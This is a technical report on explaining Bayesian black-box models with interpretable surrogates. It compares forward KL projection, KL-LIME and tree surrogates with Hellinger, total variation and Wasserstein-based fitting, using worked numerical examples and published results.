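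An analyst can fit one surrogate to the average of a Bayesian model's predictions over posterior draws, or a separate surrogate to each draw, and the explanations can differ greatly. Suppose that in half the draws the word "visit" raises a comment's spam probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and in the other half lowers it to 0.1. The average is 0.5 with or without the word, so a logistic surrogate fitted to the average gives "visit" a weight of zero. Surrogates fitted to single draws give it a weight of 2.2 or −2.2. The training data leave the direction of the word's effect undecided, but someone who sees only the zero would think that the black box ignores the word.

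### Projecting one draw at a time

Statisticians were fitting simpler models to single posterior draws long before LIME. In *Model Choice in Generalized Linear Models*, Goutis and Robert (1998) studied whether a regression could do without some of its terms. For each parameter value of the full model, they found the closest model without those terms, as measured by KL divergence, and called it the projection. They then used the posterior distribution of that smallest divergence to judge whether the simpler model was good enough.

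With $\theta^{(s)}$ for one draw of the black box's parameters, $\phi$ for the surrogate's parameters and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the inputs, the projection is

$$\phi^{(s)}=\underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x_i,\theta^{(s)})\,\big\|\,q(y\mid x_i,\phi)\big)$$

The analyst repeats this for every draw and treats the resulting $\phi^{(s)}$ as posterior draws for the surrogate, so only the full model needs a prior.

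*Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2018) treats minimising the divergence between the model's and the surrogate's averaged predictive distributions as the ideal, but explains that this is hard because the surrogate's average is inside a logarithm, so all its parameter draws have to be chosen jointly. Projecting each draw separately replaces this joint problem with many small ones.

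The replacement is also stricter because KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between the averaged predictions is never larger than the average divergence over the draws and can be much smaller. For example, a surrogate might not be allowed to use the word "visit", which appears in half the comments. Its best spam probability might then be 0.7 in half the draws and 0.3 in the other half, with a forward KL of 0.10 in every draw. Averaged over the draws, the surrogate and the black box both give 0.5 for every comment, so the divergence is zero and only the draw-by-draw loss detects that the surrogate is missing an important word.

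Each small problem is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, because minimising forward KL maximises the expected log-likelihood. Nott and Leng (2009), in *Bayesian projection approaches to variable selection and exploring model uncertainty*, credit Dupuis and Robert (2003) with observing that standard regression software can do this if the analyst replaces the observed outcomes with the full model's mean predictions and "fits to the fit". Piironen and colleagues point out that this works for a black box with any outcome distribution, as long as the surrogate's belongs to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions. An analyst can therefore find the best surrogate from the black box's means even when the divergence has no simple formula.

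Fitting a surrogate to each of a thousand draws requires a thousand fits. A single fit to the average prediction takes the least computation, but it gives the zero weight for "visit". As a compromise, Piironen and colleagues propose grouping the draws by the similarity of their predictions, then fitting one surrogate to each group's average. In the example, two groups would be enough to recover both 2.2 and −2.2. The grouping uses only predictions, so the method suits a black box that returns a prediction for each draw. It doesn't work if the black box returns only averages, because averaging removes the disagreement between draws.

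### Selecting variables and explaining a model

This step is part of a longer procedure called projection predictive variable selection. *Using reference models in variable selection* (2020) describes the usual order. The analyst fits a full "reference" model, finds a candidate submodel of each size, projects the reference model's draws onto each submodel, and keeps the smallest one whose predictive score is close enough to the reference model's.

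This kind of fitting is usually used for prediction from scarce data, where the reference model helps by filtering out noise. Piironen and colleagues simulated 30 observations of 500 features, 150 of which carried information about the outcome. Ranking the features by correlation with a reference model's predictions separated the informative ones from the rest much better than ranking them by correlation with the noisy outcomes.

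The procedure looks for a minimal set of features, which Piironen and colleagues distinguish from finding every feature related to the outcome. If a black box relies equally on two nearly identical measurements, a sparse surrogate can drop either one with almost no increase in KL divergence. A feature's absence from the surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the black box doesn't use it.

A tiny submodel can also pass the test because the reference model has learned little from the features. In a medical example in *Projection predictive variable selection for discrete response families with finite support* (2023), the reference model's predictions came largely from its intercepts. A submodel of size 1 scored within one standard error of the reference model, so an automatic rule would have accepted it.

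### Relative explanatory power

A KL divergence of 0.06 is hard to judge on its own. Dupuis and Robert put it on a scale by comparing it with the loss of a null model, which ignores all the features and makes the same prediction for every input. Peltola writes their measure, relative explanatory power, as

$$1-\frac{\delta(M\|M_s)}{\delta(M\|M_0)}$$

where $\delta$ is the forward KL averaged over inputs and draws, $M$ is the full model, $M_s$ the simpler one and $M_0$ the null model. A perfect copy scores 1 and the null model scores 0. Dupuis and Robert choose the smallest model whose relative loss, the fraction in the formula, is below a chosen limit.

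The measure resembles $R^2$, the share of variation that a regression accounts for. For a single draw, the two are equal if both models predict a number with Gaussian noise of the same fixed variance. Each KL divergence is then a squared difference divided by $2\sigma^2$, and that factor cancels, leaving 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the null model's. Here $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the black box's predictions the surrogate accounts for, not the variation in real outcomes.

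$R^2$ and relative explanatory power differ if the surrogate's variance is also fitted. Nott and Leng show that the best variance, $\sigma_S^2$, is the noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. Substituting it into their formula gives a KL divergence of $\frac12\ln(\sigma_S^2/\sigma^2)$ per input. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the black box's predictions have a variance of 9 across inputs, and the surrogate's mean squared difference from them is 1. Then $R^2$ is $1-1/9=0.89$, but relative explanatory power is $1-\ln2/\ln10=0.70$.

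Relative explanatory power and $R^2$ also differ for classifiers. The earlier spam classifier gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.70 and 0.99 to comments with zero, one and two links, and the null model gives all three the average, 0.68. The logistic surrogate fitted without a penalty has a relative explanatory power of 0.94 and an $R^2$ on the probabilities of 0.97, compared with 0.68 and 0.78 for the surrogate with a lasso penalty. Comments with two links account for 58% of the unpenalised surrogate's KL but 17% of its squared error, because KL gives an error more weight when the black box is nearly certain.

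Dupuis and Robert had another reason for using the ratio. When the models are nested and the fit has no penalty, the divergence from the full model to the null model equals the divergence from the full model to the submodel plus the divergence from the submodel to the null model. A relative loss below 10% then means that the submodel keeps at least 90% of the full model's explanatory power.

This guarantee doesn't hold under a lasso penalty. The penalised spam surrogate scores 0.68, but its divergence from the null model is only 24% of the black box's because the penalty has pulled its predictions towards the average. The score doesn't fully reflect this shrinkage. Refitting the surrogate on the chosen features without the penalty would restore the additive relationship.

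The ratio can also mislead when the black box's predictions hardly vary over the comparison inputs. If the null model's KL is 0.002 and the surrogate's is 0.001, the surrogate scores only 0.5, although both models match the black box almost perfectly. Reporting the KL alongside the ratio avoids this problem.

### KL-LIME

Peltola's KL-LIME applies the projection around one prediction. It works as follows:

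1. Choose the case $x$ to explain and a locality distribution around it.
2. Sample variations $z_1,\dots,z_N$ from that distribution, and record the simplified form $z_i'$ of each one, such as which words or pixels remain.
3. Draw a set of parameters $\theta^{(l)}$ from the black box's posterior, and compute its predictive distribution for every variation.
4. Find the surrogate parameters that minimise the average forward KL plus a complexity penalty:

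$$\hat\phi^{(l)}=\underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid z_i,\theta^{(l)})\,\big\|\,q(y\mid z_i',\phi)\big)+\Omega(\phi)$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other draws, and report the mean and the spread of the surrogates' weights.

The analyst draws the variations directly from the locality distribution, so they need no further weighting. If the black box isn't Bayesian, the procedure reduces to a single fit. The outcome can be a class, a count, a continuous quantity or a partly observed survival time, as long as the analyst can minimise the KL divergence between the two predictive distributions.

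Peltola demonstrated the method on a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Exact Bayesian inference is impractical for such a network, so Peltola used dropout, which switches off each unit it applies to with probability 0.2. Running the network with 100 random dropout patterns gave approximate draws from the posterior. To explain one image, Peltola made 1,000 variations of it by turning random pixels white, in varying proportions. The surrogate was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and its inputs recorded which pixels had been kept.

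One of the images was an 8 that the network had classified as a 3. As the surrogate used more pixels, its relative explanatory power rose and then levelled off near 0.85. The remaining gap suggests that the network's output depended on combinations of pixels that a sum of separate pixel weights cannot express. Peltola displayed an explanation with a score of 0.8. The left side of the digit's upper loop counted towards an 8, as expected, since a 3 is open there, while parts of the right side counted towards a 3. For another image, a 3 that the network had classified as an 8, the explanation pointed to an elongated curve at the lower left.

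### What the spread over draws shows

In the explanation of the misclassified 8, the weights varied most between draws on the left side of the upper loop, where the strokes supported the right answer. A map of the average weights would not have shown this variation.

Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 dropout patterns on a network early in training and again when it was fully trained. Early on, the upper loop of the digit counted towards a 3 under some patterns and towards an 8 under others, and the variance was spread evenly over the digit. After training, each part mostly counted in the same direction under every pattern, but by different amounts.

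This spread reflects uncertainty about the black box's parameters, unlike the intervals that Slack and colleagues put around LIME's coefficients, which mostly reflect how few variations the analyst has sampled. The spread doesn't include error from the surrogate's shortcomings. If every draw contains the same interaction between two pixels, every surrogate misses it in the same way, and the spread stays small. The spread is also only as accurate as the approximation to the posterior, which Peltola describes as rough for dropout.

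Fitting a surrogate to each draw carries the uncertainty into the explanation, so doing this with LIME's squared-error surrogate would also give a spread of weights. Forward KL adds a comparison of whole predictive distributions, which matters when draws differ in their noise as well as in their means.

### Interpretability as a utility

Some researchers make a Bayesian model readable by choosing a prior that favours short rule lists or few features. Afrabandpey and colleagues argue against this because a prior should express beliefs about how the data arose, whereas the wish for a readable model is a user's preference. Mixing the two can make the predictions worse, with no reason to expect a good trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. It is also unclear how to write such a prior for a neural network. They would still include a constraint in the prior if it described how the data arose.

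In their alternative, the analyst first builds the most accurate model available, then chooses the surrogate that maximises a utility, a score that rises with closeness to the black box and falls with the surrogate's complexity. This is the minimisation problem from the start of the report with its sign reversed. Anyone explaining an existing black box has to work this way, because changing the prior would change the model being explained.

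An example with noisy observations of a smooth curve illustrates the argument. A regression tree of depth 4 fitted directly to the observations followed the noise. A tree of the same depth fitted to the predictions of a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian model of smooth functions, stayed much closer to the true curve.

### How the black box's variance enters the tree

For numerical predictions, Afrabandpey and colleagues use a tree with a value $\mu_j$ in each leaf and one variance $\sigma^2$ for the whole tree. Let the black box's predictive distribution at input $i$ have mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$, and let $j(i)$ be the leaf that the input reaches. They maximise

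$$-\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2S\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^S\Big[v_i+\big(m_i-\mu_{j(i)}\big)^2\Big]-\alpha b$$

where $S$ is the number of inputs, $b$ the number of leaves and $\alpha$ the charge per leaf. The best value for a leaf is the plain average of the $m_i$ in it, whatever their variances. The best tree variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1S\sum_i v_i+\frac1S\sum_i\big(m_i-\mu_{j(i)}\big)^2$$

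The black box's variance therefore affects the tree's uncertainty but not its leaf values. Suppose half the posterior draws predict 270 (in thousands) for one house and half predict 290, each with a standard deviation of 20. The predictive mean is 280, and the variance is 400 from noise plus 100 from the disagreement between draws. A second house has a mean of 320 and the same variance. A tree with a single leaf covering only these two houses has a leaf value of 300 and a variance of $500+400=900$, where 500 is the black box's variance and 400 comes from the difference between the two houses' means. The tree's standard deviation is 30, compared with about 22 for the black box.

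That 30 combines noise, uncertainty about parameters and the error of treating two different houses alike. A reader cannot tell from the tree alone how much each contributes. Afrabandpey and colleagues' algorithm fits one tree to the overall predictive means, so it does not show how the explanation varies between draws. Fitting a tree to each draw would show this, but trees with different splits are harder to average than weights.

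The average of the $v_i$ is the same for every tree, so among trees with the same number of leaves, the one with the best utility is the one with the smallest squared error on the black box's means. The variance matters only when comparing trees of different sizes. Pruning minimises $\ln\hat\sigma^2+\alpha b$, so if an extra leaf lowers the mean squared error from 4 to 1, the first term falls by $\ln(5/2)=0.92$ when the average variance is 1, but by only $\ln(104/101)=0.03$ when it is 100. With a penalty of 0.1 per leaf, the split lowers the total only in the first case. Afrabandpey and colleagues set the penalty by cross-validation, which could offset some of this effect. A tree with a separate variance in each leaf, which they mention but don't use in the derivation, could choose different splits from least squares even at the same size.

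### Results for whole models and single predictions

Afrabandpey and colleagues tested global surrogates on seven datasets, including baseball salaries, bike rentals and wine quality. The black box was BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small trees. On average over 50 runs, trees fitted to BART predicted held-out outcomes more accurately than trees of the same size fitted directly to the data, except for trees of size 3 on the auto-risk data. The advantage was statistically significant on every dataset for trees of moderate size, but not for the smallest trees. More accurate black boxes also produced more accurate surrogates.

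Afrabandpey and colleagues compared their trees with two other ways of simplifying a forest, BATrees and node harvest. On the baseball data, their tree with 10 leaves had an error of 755, compared with 783 for node harvest with about 36 nodes and 1,020 for BATrees with about 15 leaves. Those methods started from random forests rather than BART, so the black box differed as well as the fitting method. Stability improved less clearly. When they refitted the trees to resampled data, body fat was the only dataset where the surrogates resembled each other significantly more than directly fitted trees did.

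All these global errors are measured against real outcomes, so they support the two-stage approach as a way to build an accurate small tree but don't measure how faithfully the tree reproduces BART.

The local experiment does measure fidelity, using a locally weighted squared error. For each test case, Afrabandpey and colleagues drew 200 nearby inputs, fitted a tree of depth 3 or less to BART's predictions and compared it with LIME. They restricted LIME to two features because the trees used an average of 2.03 for Boston housing and 2.4 for auto risk. A footnote gives LIME's errors with three features.

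| Dataset | LIME, two features | Tree | LIME, three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 4.86 | 2.94 | **2.48** |
| Auto risk | 0.014 | 0.010 | **0.006** |

The tree beats two-feature LIME but loses to three-feature LIME, so which method looks better depends on how one compares the complexity of a tree with that of a linear formula. A tree of depth 3 can have eight leaves and use the same feature several times, so counting features may understate its complexity.

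The experiment also provides almost no evidence on how KL compares with squared error, because it compares trees with linear models, and at a given size the tree objective favours the same tree as least squares. A test of the loss would need to keep the surrogate family, inputs and complexity fixed, and use a black box for which the two losses favour different surrogates, such as a confident classifier. Peltola's demonstration used a classifier but did not compare KL-LIME with LIME.

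### When the divergence is hard to minimise

Most later work on projection has extended it to more complicated models. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) adapted it to nonlinear functions, and *Projection Predictive Inference for Generalized Linear and Additive Multilevel Models* (2020) extended it to models with group-specific effects, such as a separate baseline for each hospital. According to *Advances in projection predictive inference* (2023), projpred, which implements these methods, is the most downloaded R package for Bayesian variable selection. The same paper cites evidence that other parts of the procedure contribute to its good performance, so the method's success isn't evidence for the KL projection alone.

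Outside the exponential family, minimising KL is no longer the same as fitting to the black box's means. This affects ratings on an ordered scale and many models of survival times. Catalina, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Latent Space Projection Predictive Inference*, avoid the difficulty by comparing the models one step earlier. Such models first compute an unbounded score, the latent predictor, and then convert it into a distribution of outcomes. Catalina and colleagues approximate the distribution of that score by a Gaussian and minimise KL there, which turns the projection into least squares. (Summaries based on Wasserstein distance take another route and need no ratio of densities.)

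In simulations with 100 observations and up to 500 features, the latent projection predicted held-out ratings and survival times better than methods that treated the outcomes themselves as Gaussian. It sometimes predicted better than the full model, and Catalina and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting by the latter.

The latent projection also helped with yes-or-no outcomes, for which the ordinary KL projection exists but can fail numerically. One model used data on 211 kākāpō, an endangered parrot, to predict egg fertility, with a separate baseline for each bird. The ordinary projection had trouble converging once it included those baselines, and it never matched the full model's predictive performance, whereas the latent projection did. Catalina and colleagues warn that the latent projection may do worse when the scores are far from Gaussian, and they suggest checking a histogram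 of the differences between the two models' scores.

In a logistic model, however, the latent predictor is the log-odds, so projecting on the latent scale minimises squared error on log-odds rather than forward KL on the outcomes. A surrogate that must give different comments the same prediction, as in the earlier tree leaf, then averages their log-odds and can misstate how often the model would predict spam.

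## What do Hellinger, total variation and Wasserstein distances offer instead?

Total variation and Hellinger distance are always finite and symmetric. KL divergence is infinite when the surrogate gives zero probability to an outcome to which the black box gives positive probability, and its value can change when the two models are swapped. All three measures ignore how far apart the outcomes are, so if the black box predicts grade 3, a surrogate that predicts grade 9 scores no worse than one that predicts grade 4. Wasserstein distance takes this into account, but the analyst has to choose how to measure the distance between outcomes.

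### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities instead:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|,\qquad H^2(p,q)=\frac12\sum_k\big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2=1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}$$

Hellinger and total variation distances both lie between 0 and 1. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same event, such as "spam or threatening".

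In the earlier three-class example, surrogate A moved 0.10 of probability from "legitimate" to "spam", and surrogate B gave "threatening" a thousandth of its black-box probability. Total variation is 0.10 for A and 0.01 for B, and squared Hellinger distance is about 0.011 for A and 0.0047 for B. B is therefore closer to the black box by both measures, whereas A is closer by forward KL. If B gave "threatening" a probability of exactly zero, its total variation would still be 0.01 and its squared Hellinger distance would rise only to 0.0050. An ignored class adds just half its probability to squared Hellinger distance, so the measure penalizes a surrogate only slightly for ignoring a rare class.

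When all the relative errors are small, squared Hellinger distance is about a quarter of KL, so minimizing either gives nearly the same surrogate. They differ when the surrogate is badly wrong about a class. Forward KL is 3.6 times the squared Hellinger distance for A and 12.6 times for B.

During training, squared Hellinger distance also falls between forward KL and squared error. When the surrogate in the earlier example went from undecided to confidently wrong, the pull on its log-odds doubled under forward KL and shrank more than 1,000-fold under squared error on the probability. It shrank by a factor of about 30 under squared Hellinger distance and 2,500 under total variation.

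If a tree leaf holds two comments to which the black box gives spam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, squared Hellinger distance gives the leaf a value of 0.816, between the arithmetic mean of 0.745 and the normalized geometric mean of 0.909. With two classes, total variation is the absolute difference in spam probability, so every value from 0.50 to 0.99 does equally well. Neither measure singles out the arithmetic mean, which is the rate at which the black box would call the leaf's comments spam.

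Neither measure comes from a proper scoring rule, so the analyst needs the black box's probabilities and cannot substitute sampled labels. If the labels were drawn with a spam probability of 0.9, a surrogate fitted to them by squared Hellinger distance would output 0.988 rather than 0.9.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)/2}$$

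Because total variation is symmetric, the same bound holds for reverse KL. If either direction of KL is 0.02, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.10. *Robust, Automated, and Accurate Black-box Variational Inference* (Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound of this form to control the error in interval probabilities when a simple distribution replaces a Bayesian posterior.

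The inequality also holds for averages over inputs. The unpenalised logistic surrogate for the spam classifier had an average forward KL of 0.011, so its spam probabilities differ from the classifier's by at most 0.074 on average. The actual average difference is 0.04. However, the difference on a single input can be much larger than the average, and a bound of 0.01 is too loose to be useful for a class whose probability is only 0.01.

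A small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL. For example, the version of B that gives "threatening" zero probability has a total variation of 0.01 but an infinite forward KL. Squared Hellinger distance and total variation do bound each other, since $H^2\le\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt2\,H$, so if one is close to zero, the other is too.

### Squared Hellinger distance in practice

Two explanation methods from the University of Helsinki use squared Hellinger distance for classifiers. *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) fits a local surrogate for every data point at once and arranges the points on a two-dimensional map so that neighbours have similar surrogates. In a toy example, the black box returns the largest of three features. The map splits the data into three clusters, and each cluster's surrogate returns one of the features.

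For classifiers, the surrogates are logistic regressions. Björklund and colleagues note that KL would also work as the loss, but choose squared Hellinger distance because it is symmetric, bounded and numerically more stable, and because it is proportional to a lower bound on KL. The upper limit is useful because the method scores each surrogate on every point in the dataset, with weights that fall exponentially with distance on the map. A distant surrogate might give a probability of $10^{-20}$ to a class the black box is sure of. Before weighting, that error adds about 46 to KL but at most 1 to squared Hellinger distance.

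Their experiments are weak evidence for the measure, however, because they used squared error on the log-odds when the targets were a black-box classifier's predicted probabilities.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects a few local explanations to represent a large set. It computes every explanation's loss on every data point, then scores each point by the lowest loss among the explanations chosen so far. One version of the algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that most reduces the average loss, and this greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction. If the loss were KL, a single point where every chosen explanation had infinite loss would make the average infinite, and the algorithm could not identify which addition helped most.

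On twelve datasets, half of them for classification, as few as five explanations could come close to the fidelity of the full set of 500, and sometimes surpassed it. One black box was a random forest that distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Four logistic regressions replaced 500, and their weights agreed with physical theory. For example, they rated wider jets as more likely to come from gluons.

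Seppäläinen and colleagues also call squared Hellinger distance a more stable replacement for KL, but their main experiments don't compare the two. They use the same measure to select and score the explanations, so the results don't show whether KL would have selected different ones.

### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between outcomes:

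$$W_r(p,q)=\Big(\min_\gamma\sum_{k,l}\gamma_{kl}\,d(k,l)^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

$\gamma_{kl}$ is the probability moved from outcome $k$ to outcome $l$, and $d(k,l)$ is the distance between them. The amounts leaving each outcome must sum to its probability under the black box, and the amounts arriving must sum to its probability under the surrogate. The exponent $r$ is usually written $p$, but here $p$ is the black box's distribution. For ordered outcomes one unit apart, $W_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions, so it takes very little computation.

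Suppose that, for one essay, a black box gives grade 3 a probability of 1. A surrogate gives grade 3 a probability of 0.8 and puts the other 0.2 on either grade 4 or grade 9.

| Measure | 0.2 on grade 4 | 0.2 on grade 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Wasserstein, $r=1$ | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein, $r=2$ | 0.45 | 2.68 |

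Only the Wasserstein distance is larger for the second surrogate. This matters most when outcomes have a natural order or scale, such as grades, prices or survival times.

When the classes have no order, the analyst has to choose the distances between them. If every pair of classes is one unit apart, $W_1$ is the same as total variation. Suppose instead that "legitimate" and "spam" are one unit apart and "threatening" is $c$ units from both. Surrogate A is then 0.10 from the black box and surrogate B is about $0.01c$ from it, so A is closer whenever $c$ is above 10. An analyst who worries about missed threats can therefore choose a large $c$.

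For two Gaussian predictions with means $f$ and $g$ and standard deviations $s_f$ and $s_g$, the formula is

$$W_2^2=(f-g)^2+(s_f-s_g)^2$$

If the two models predict house prices of 300 and 310 (in thousands) with equal standard deviations, $W_2$ is 10 whatever the standard deviation. Fitting by $W_2^2$ amounts to least squares on the means plus least squares on the standard deviations. Unlike fitting by KL, it doesn't make the surrogate follow the black box more closely where the black box is more certain.

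Fitting a single bell curve to two humps is still a problem with Wasserstein distance. For the house that will sell for about 200 or 400, the best curve by $W_2$ is still centred between the humps, at 300. Its standard deviation is 91, which makes it only slightly narrower than the forward-KL curve.

Welandawe and colleagues show that a small Wasserstein distance bounds the difference between the two distributions' means, and more generally between their averages of any function that changes slowly. With $r=2$, it also bounds the difference between their covariances. But the two distributions can still give an interval very different probabilities. If the black box puts all its probability on a price of 299.9 and the surrogate puts all of its on 300.1, the distance is only 0.2, yet the probability that the price exceeds 300 is 0 under the black box and 1 under the surrogate.

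KL has the opposite weakness. A tiny probability of an extreme outcome can shift the mean a long way while barely changing KL. KL does bound Wasserstein distance if extreme outcomes are improbable enough, but Welandawe and colleagues' version of the bound loosens as the number of dimensions grows.

### Sparse summaries by Wasserstein distance

Dunipace and Trippa (2020), in *Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance*, use the distance to fit sparse linear surrogates to a black box with uncertain parameters. The uncertainty can come from posterior draws or from refitting the model to resampled data. Each of the $T$ draws gives one set of predictions for the inputs near the case of interest, so the black box becomes a cloud of $T$ points. The surrogate has $T$ draws of its own weights, which give another cloud. The objective is the distance between the clouds plus a penalty:

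$$\min_{\beta^{(1)},\dots,\beta^{(T)}}\;\min_\gamma\;\sum_z\sum_{t,t'}\gamma_{tt'}\,\big|\mu_z^{(t)}-z^\top\beta^{(t')}\big|^r+\lambda\sum_j\lVert\beta_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_z^{(t)}$ is the black box's prediction for input $z$ in draw $t$, and $\beta_j$ contains the weights of feature $j$ across all the draws. The penalty is a group lasso, which either keeps a feature in every draw or removes it from all of them.

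The search over $\gamma$ turns out to be unnecessary. Both clouds have $T$ equally weighted points, so some cheapest plan pairs each black-box draw with exactly one surrogate draw. The surrogate's draws have no fixed order, so they can be renumbered until draw $t$ is paired with draw $t$, which leaves the penalty unchanged. What remains is an ordinary regression for each draw, linked only by the penalty:

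$$\min_{\beta^{(1)},\dots,\beta^{(T)}}\;\frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_z\big|\mu_z^{(t)}-z^\top\beta^{(t)}\big|^r+\lambda\sum_j\lVert\beta_j\rVert_2$$

With $r=2$, this is least squares, which Dunipace and Trippa point out is equivalent to the KL projection for a Bayesian model with Gaussian outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, their fit minimises squared error on log-odds, as the latent projection does. The Wasserstein objective therefore often gives the same surrogate as a more familiar loss.

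Other exponents give different surrogates. With $r=1$ the fit tolerates a few large errors, and with $r=\infty$ it minimises the largest error. In a simulation with 20 features, repeated 100 times, surrogates fitted with $r=2$ and $r=\infty$ approximated the full model's predictive distribution well with two or three features, while those fitted with $r=1$ needed more. But the $r=1$ surrogates came closer to the full model's coefficients. The predictive distributions were compared using $W_2$, which favours the surrogates fitted with $r=2$.

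A second simulation used a neural network as the black box and compared the surrogates' weights with the network's slopes near one case. This time $r=1$ and $r=\infty$ did well with three or four features, so neither simulation settles which exponent to use in general.

### When the pairing of draws matters

Pairing does matter in another version of the method, which summarises a model that is already linear. This version keeps the model's own coefficients and only switches features off. In a toy example, the model had coefficients of −0.1, −0.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The case to explain had values of 100 and 90 for the first two features and 0.01 for the others, so the two features with the smallest coefficients were enough to reproduce the prediction.

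Because its coefficients are fixed, the reduced model can't be refitted to each draw. Suppose the full model predicts 1.0 in one draw and 2.0 in another, while the reduced model predicts 2.1 and 1.1, respectively. The mean squared difference across draws is 1.01, but the squared Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, because it pairs 1.0 with 1.1 and 2.0 with 2.1. The reduced model reproduces the spread of predictions but is off by about 1 in both draws. A small Wasserstein distance is reassuring if readers need only the spread, but not if they want to know how each set of parameters leads to its prediction.

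### The glioblastoma application

Dunipace and Trippa applied their method to survival predictions for 157 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The black box was a BART model fitted to 141 of the patients, with 2,000 posterior draws. The surrogates were additive models in which each feature's effect could change over time, fitted to the predicted survival curves on the log-odds scale.

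Dunipace and Trippa measured fidelity by a Wasserstein $R^2$, which is relative explanatory power with $W_2^2$ in place of KL. The null model used only how much of the tumour surgeons had removed. The score was 0.85 on the training patients, 0.82 on 15 validation patients and 0.82 on a single test patient. It is the fraction by which the surrogate reduces the null model's squared distance from the black-box model, although Dunipace and Trippa describe it as a reduction in the distance itself. At 0.82, the surrogate's distance is $\sqrt{0.18}$, or 42%, of the null model's.

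The extent of surgery had a much larger effect than the other features. The surrogate for the test patient mostly resembled the one for the training patients, but its estimated effect of age changed from negative to positive, on average, near the end of the follow-up period. The paper's experiments compare exponents and algorithms with each other, not with the KL projection.

### SMILE and the weights on the inputs

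SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations), introduced in Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, uses Wasserstein distance to compare inputs rather than predictions. Like LIME, it generates variations on a case. It then draws a small cloud of further samples around the original and around each variation, and weights each variation by $\exp(-W^2/\sigma^2)$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between its cloud and the original's. The surrogate is still a weighted linear regression, so SMILE changes the locality distribution $\pi$ and leaves squared error as the measure $D$. *Geo-SMILE* (2026), an extension to geographical data, describes the original method in the same way.

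Aslansefat and colleagues tested SMILE on a model built to make explanations highlight an irrelevant feature. That feature received 99.6% of the total attribution from LIME, 32.1% from SMILE and 24.9% from SHAP. The improvement over LIME may not come from Wasserstein distance. For a numerical feature, the Wasserstein distance between two clouds with the same spread is nearly the ordinary distance between their centres, differing only by sampling noise. SMILE also averages the black box's predictions over each cloud, which could by itself make the explanation harder to manipulate.

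Wasserstein distance can also define what the surrogate predicts. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, explains models that produce text or images, whose outputs are not single numbers. The method changes the words in a prompt, uses Wasserstein distance to measure how far the output shifts, and fits a linear surrogate to that distance. A distance has no sign, so the weights show how much a word affects the output but not in which direction.

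### Direct comparisons with KL

No published experiment seems to have fitted the same interpretable surrogate to the same black box with both KL and one of these distances, then compared the explanations. The closest evidence comes from distillation studies, which again measure the student model's performance.

Lv, Yang and Li (2024), in *Wasserstein Distance Rivals Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Knowledge Distillation*, compared Wasserstein distance with KL on ImageNet photographs. Their Wasserstein distance penalizes confusing a dog with a wolf less than confusing a dog with a car. A student trained without a teacher was 69.75% accurate. Distillation with KL raised this to 71.03%, and distillation with Wasserstein distance raised it to 72.04%. When they separated the correct class from the others in the loss, Wasserstein distance reached 72.49%, compared with 71.96% for the better of two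 KL variants. Each training step took about 1.3 times as long with Wasserstein distance as with KL.

*WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) did the same for language models, using distances that treat "sofa" and "couch" as close and "apple" as far from both. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters was trained to imitate a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion, and the student's answers were scored by their overlap with reference answers.

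| Loss | Average overlap, higher is better |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 17.2 |
| Reverse KL | 19.4 |
| Generalised Jensen–Shannon | 20.3 |
| Total variation | 20.5 |
| Wasserstein-based | **22.5** |

Total variation did better than either direction of KL even though it ignores what words mean, so accounting for how close words are in meaning isn't the only way to improve on KL here.

Na and colleagues tested how much the distances between words contribute by scrambling them, in a setup that also used other recent distillation techniques. The average overlap fell from 23.9 to 23.5, about the same as the strongest rival method's. When all words were equally far apart, it fell to 22.1. Meaningful distances therefore helped, but less than the table's gap between KL and the Wasserstein-based loss might suggest. Training took about twice as long.

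Exact Wasserstein distances are too slow to compute over a whole vocabulary, so both methods use a smoothed approximation. With smoothing, the loss is generally no longer lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Na and colleagues subtract correction terms so that an exact match gives the lowest loss again, and this improved their results. An analyst with only ten grades can compute the exact distance and avoid the problem.

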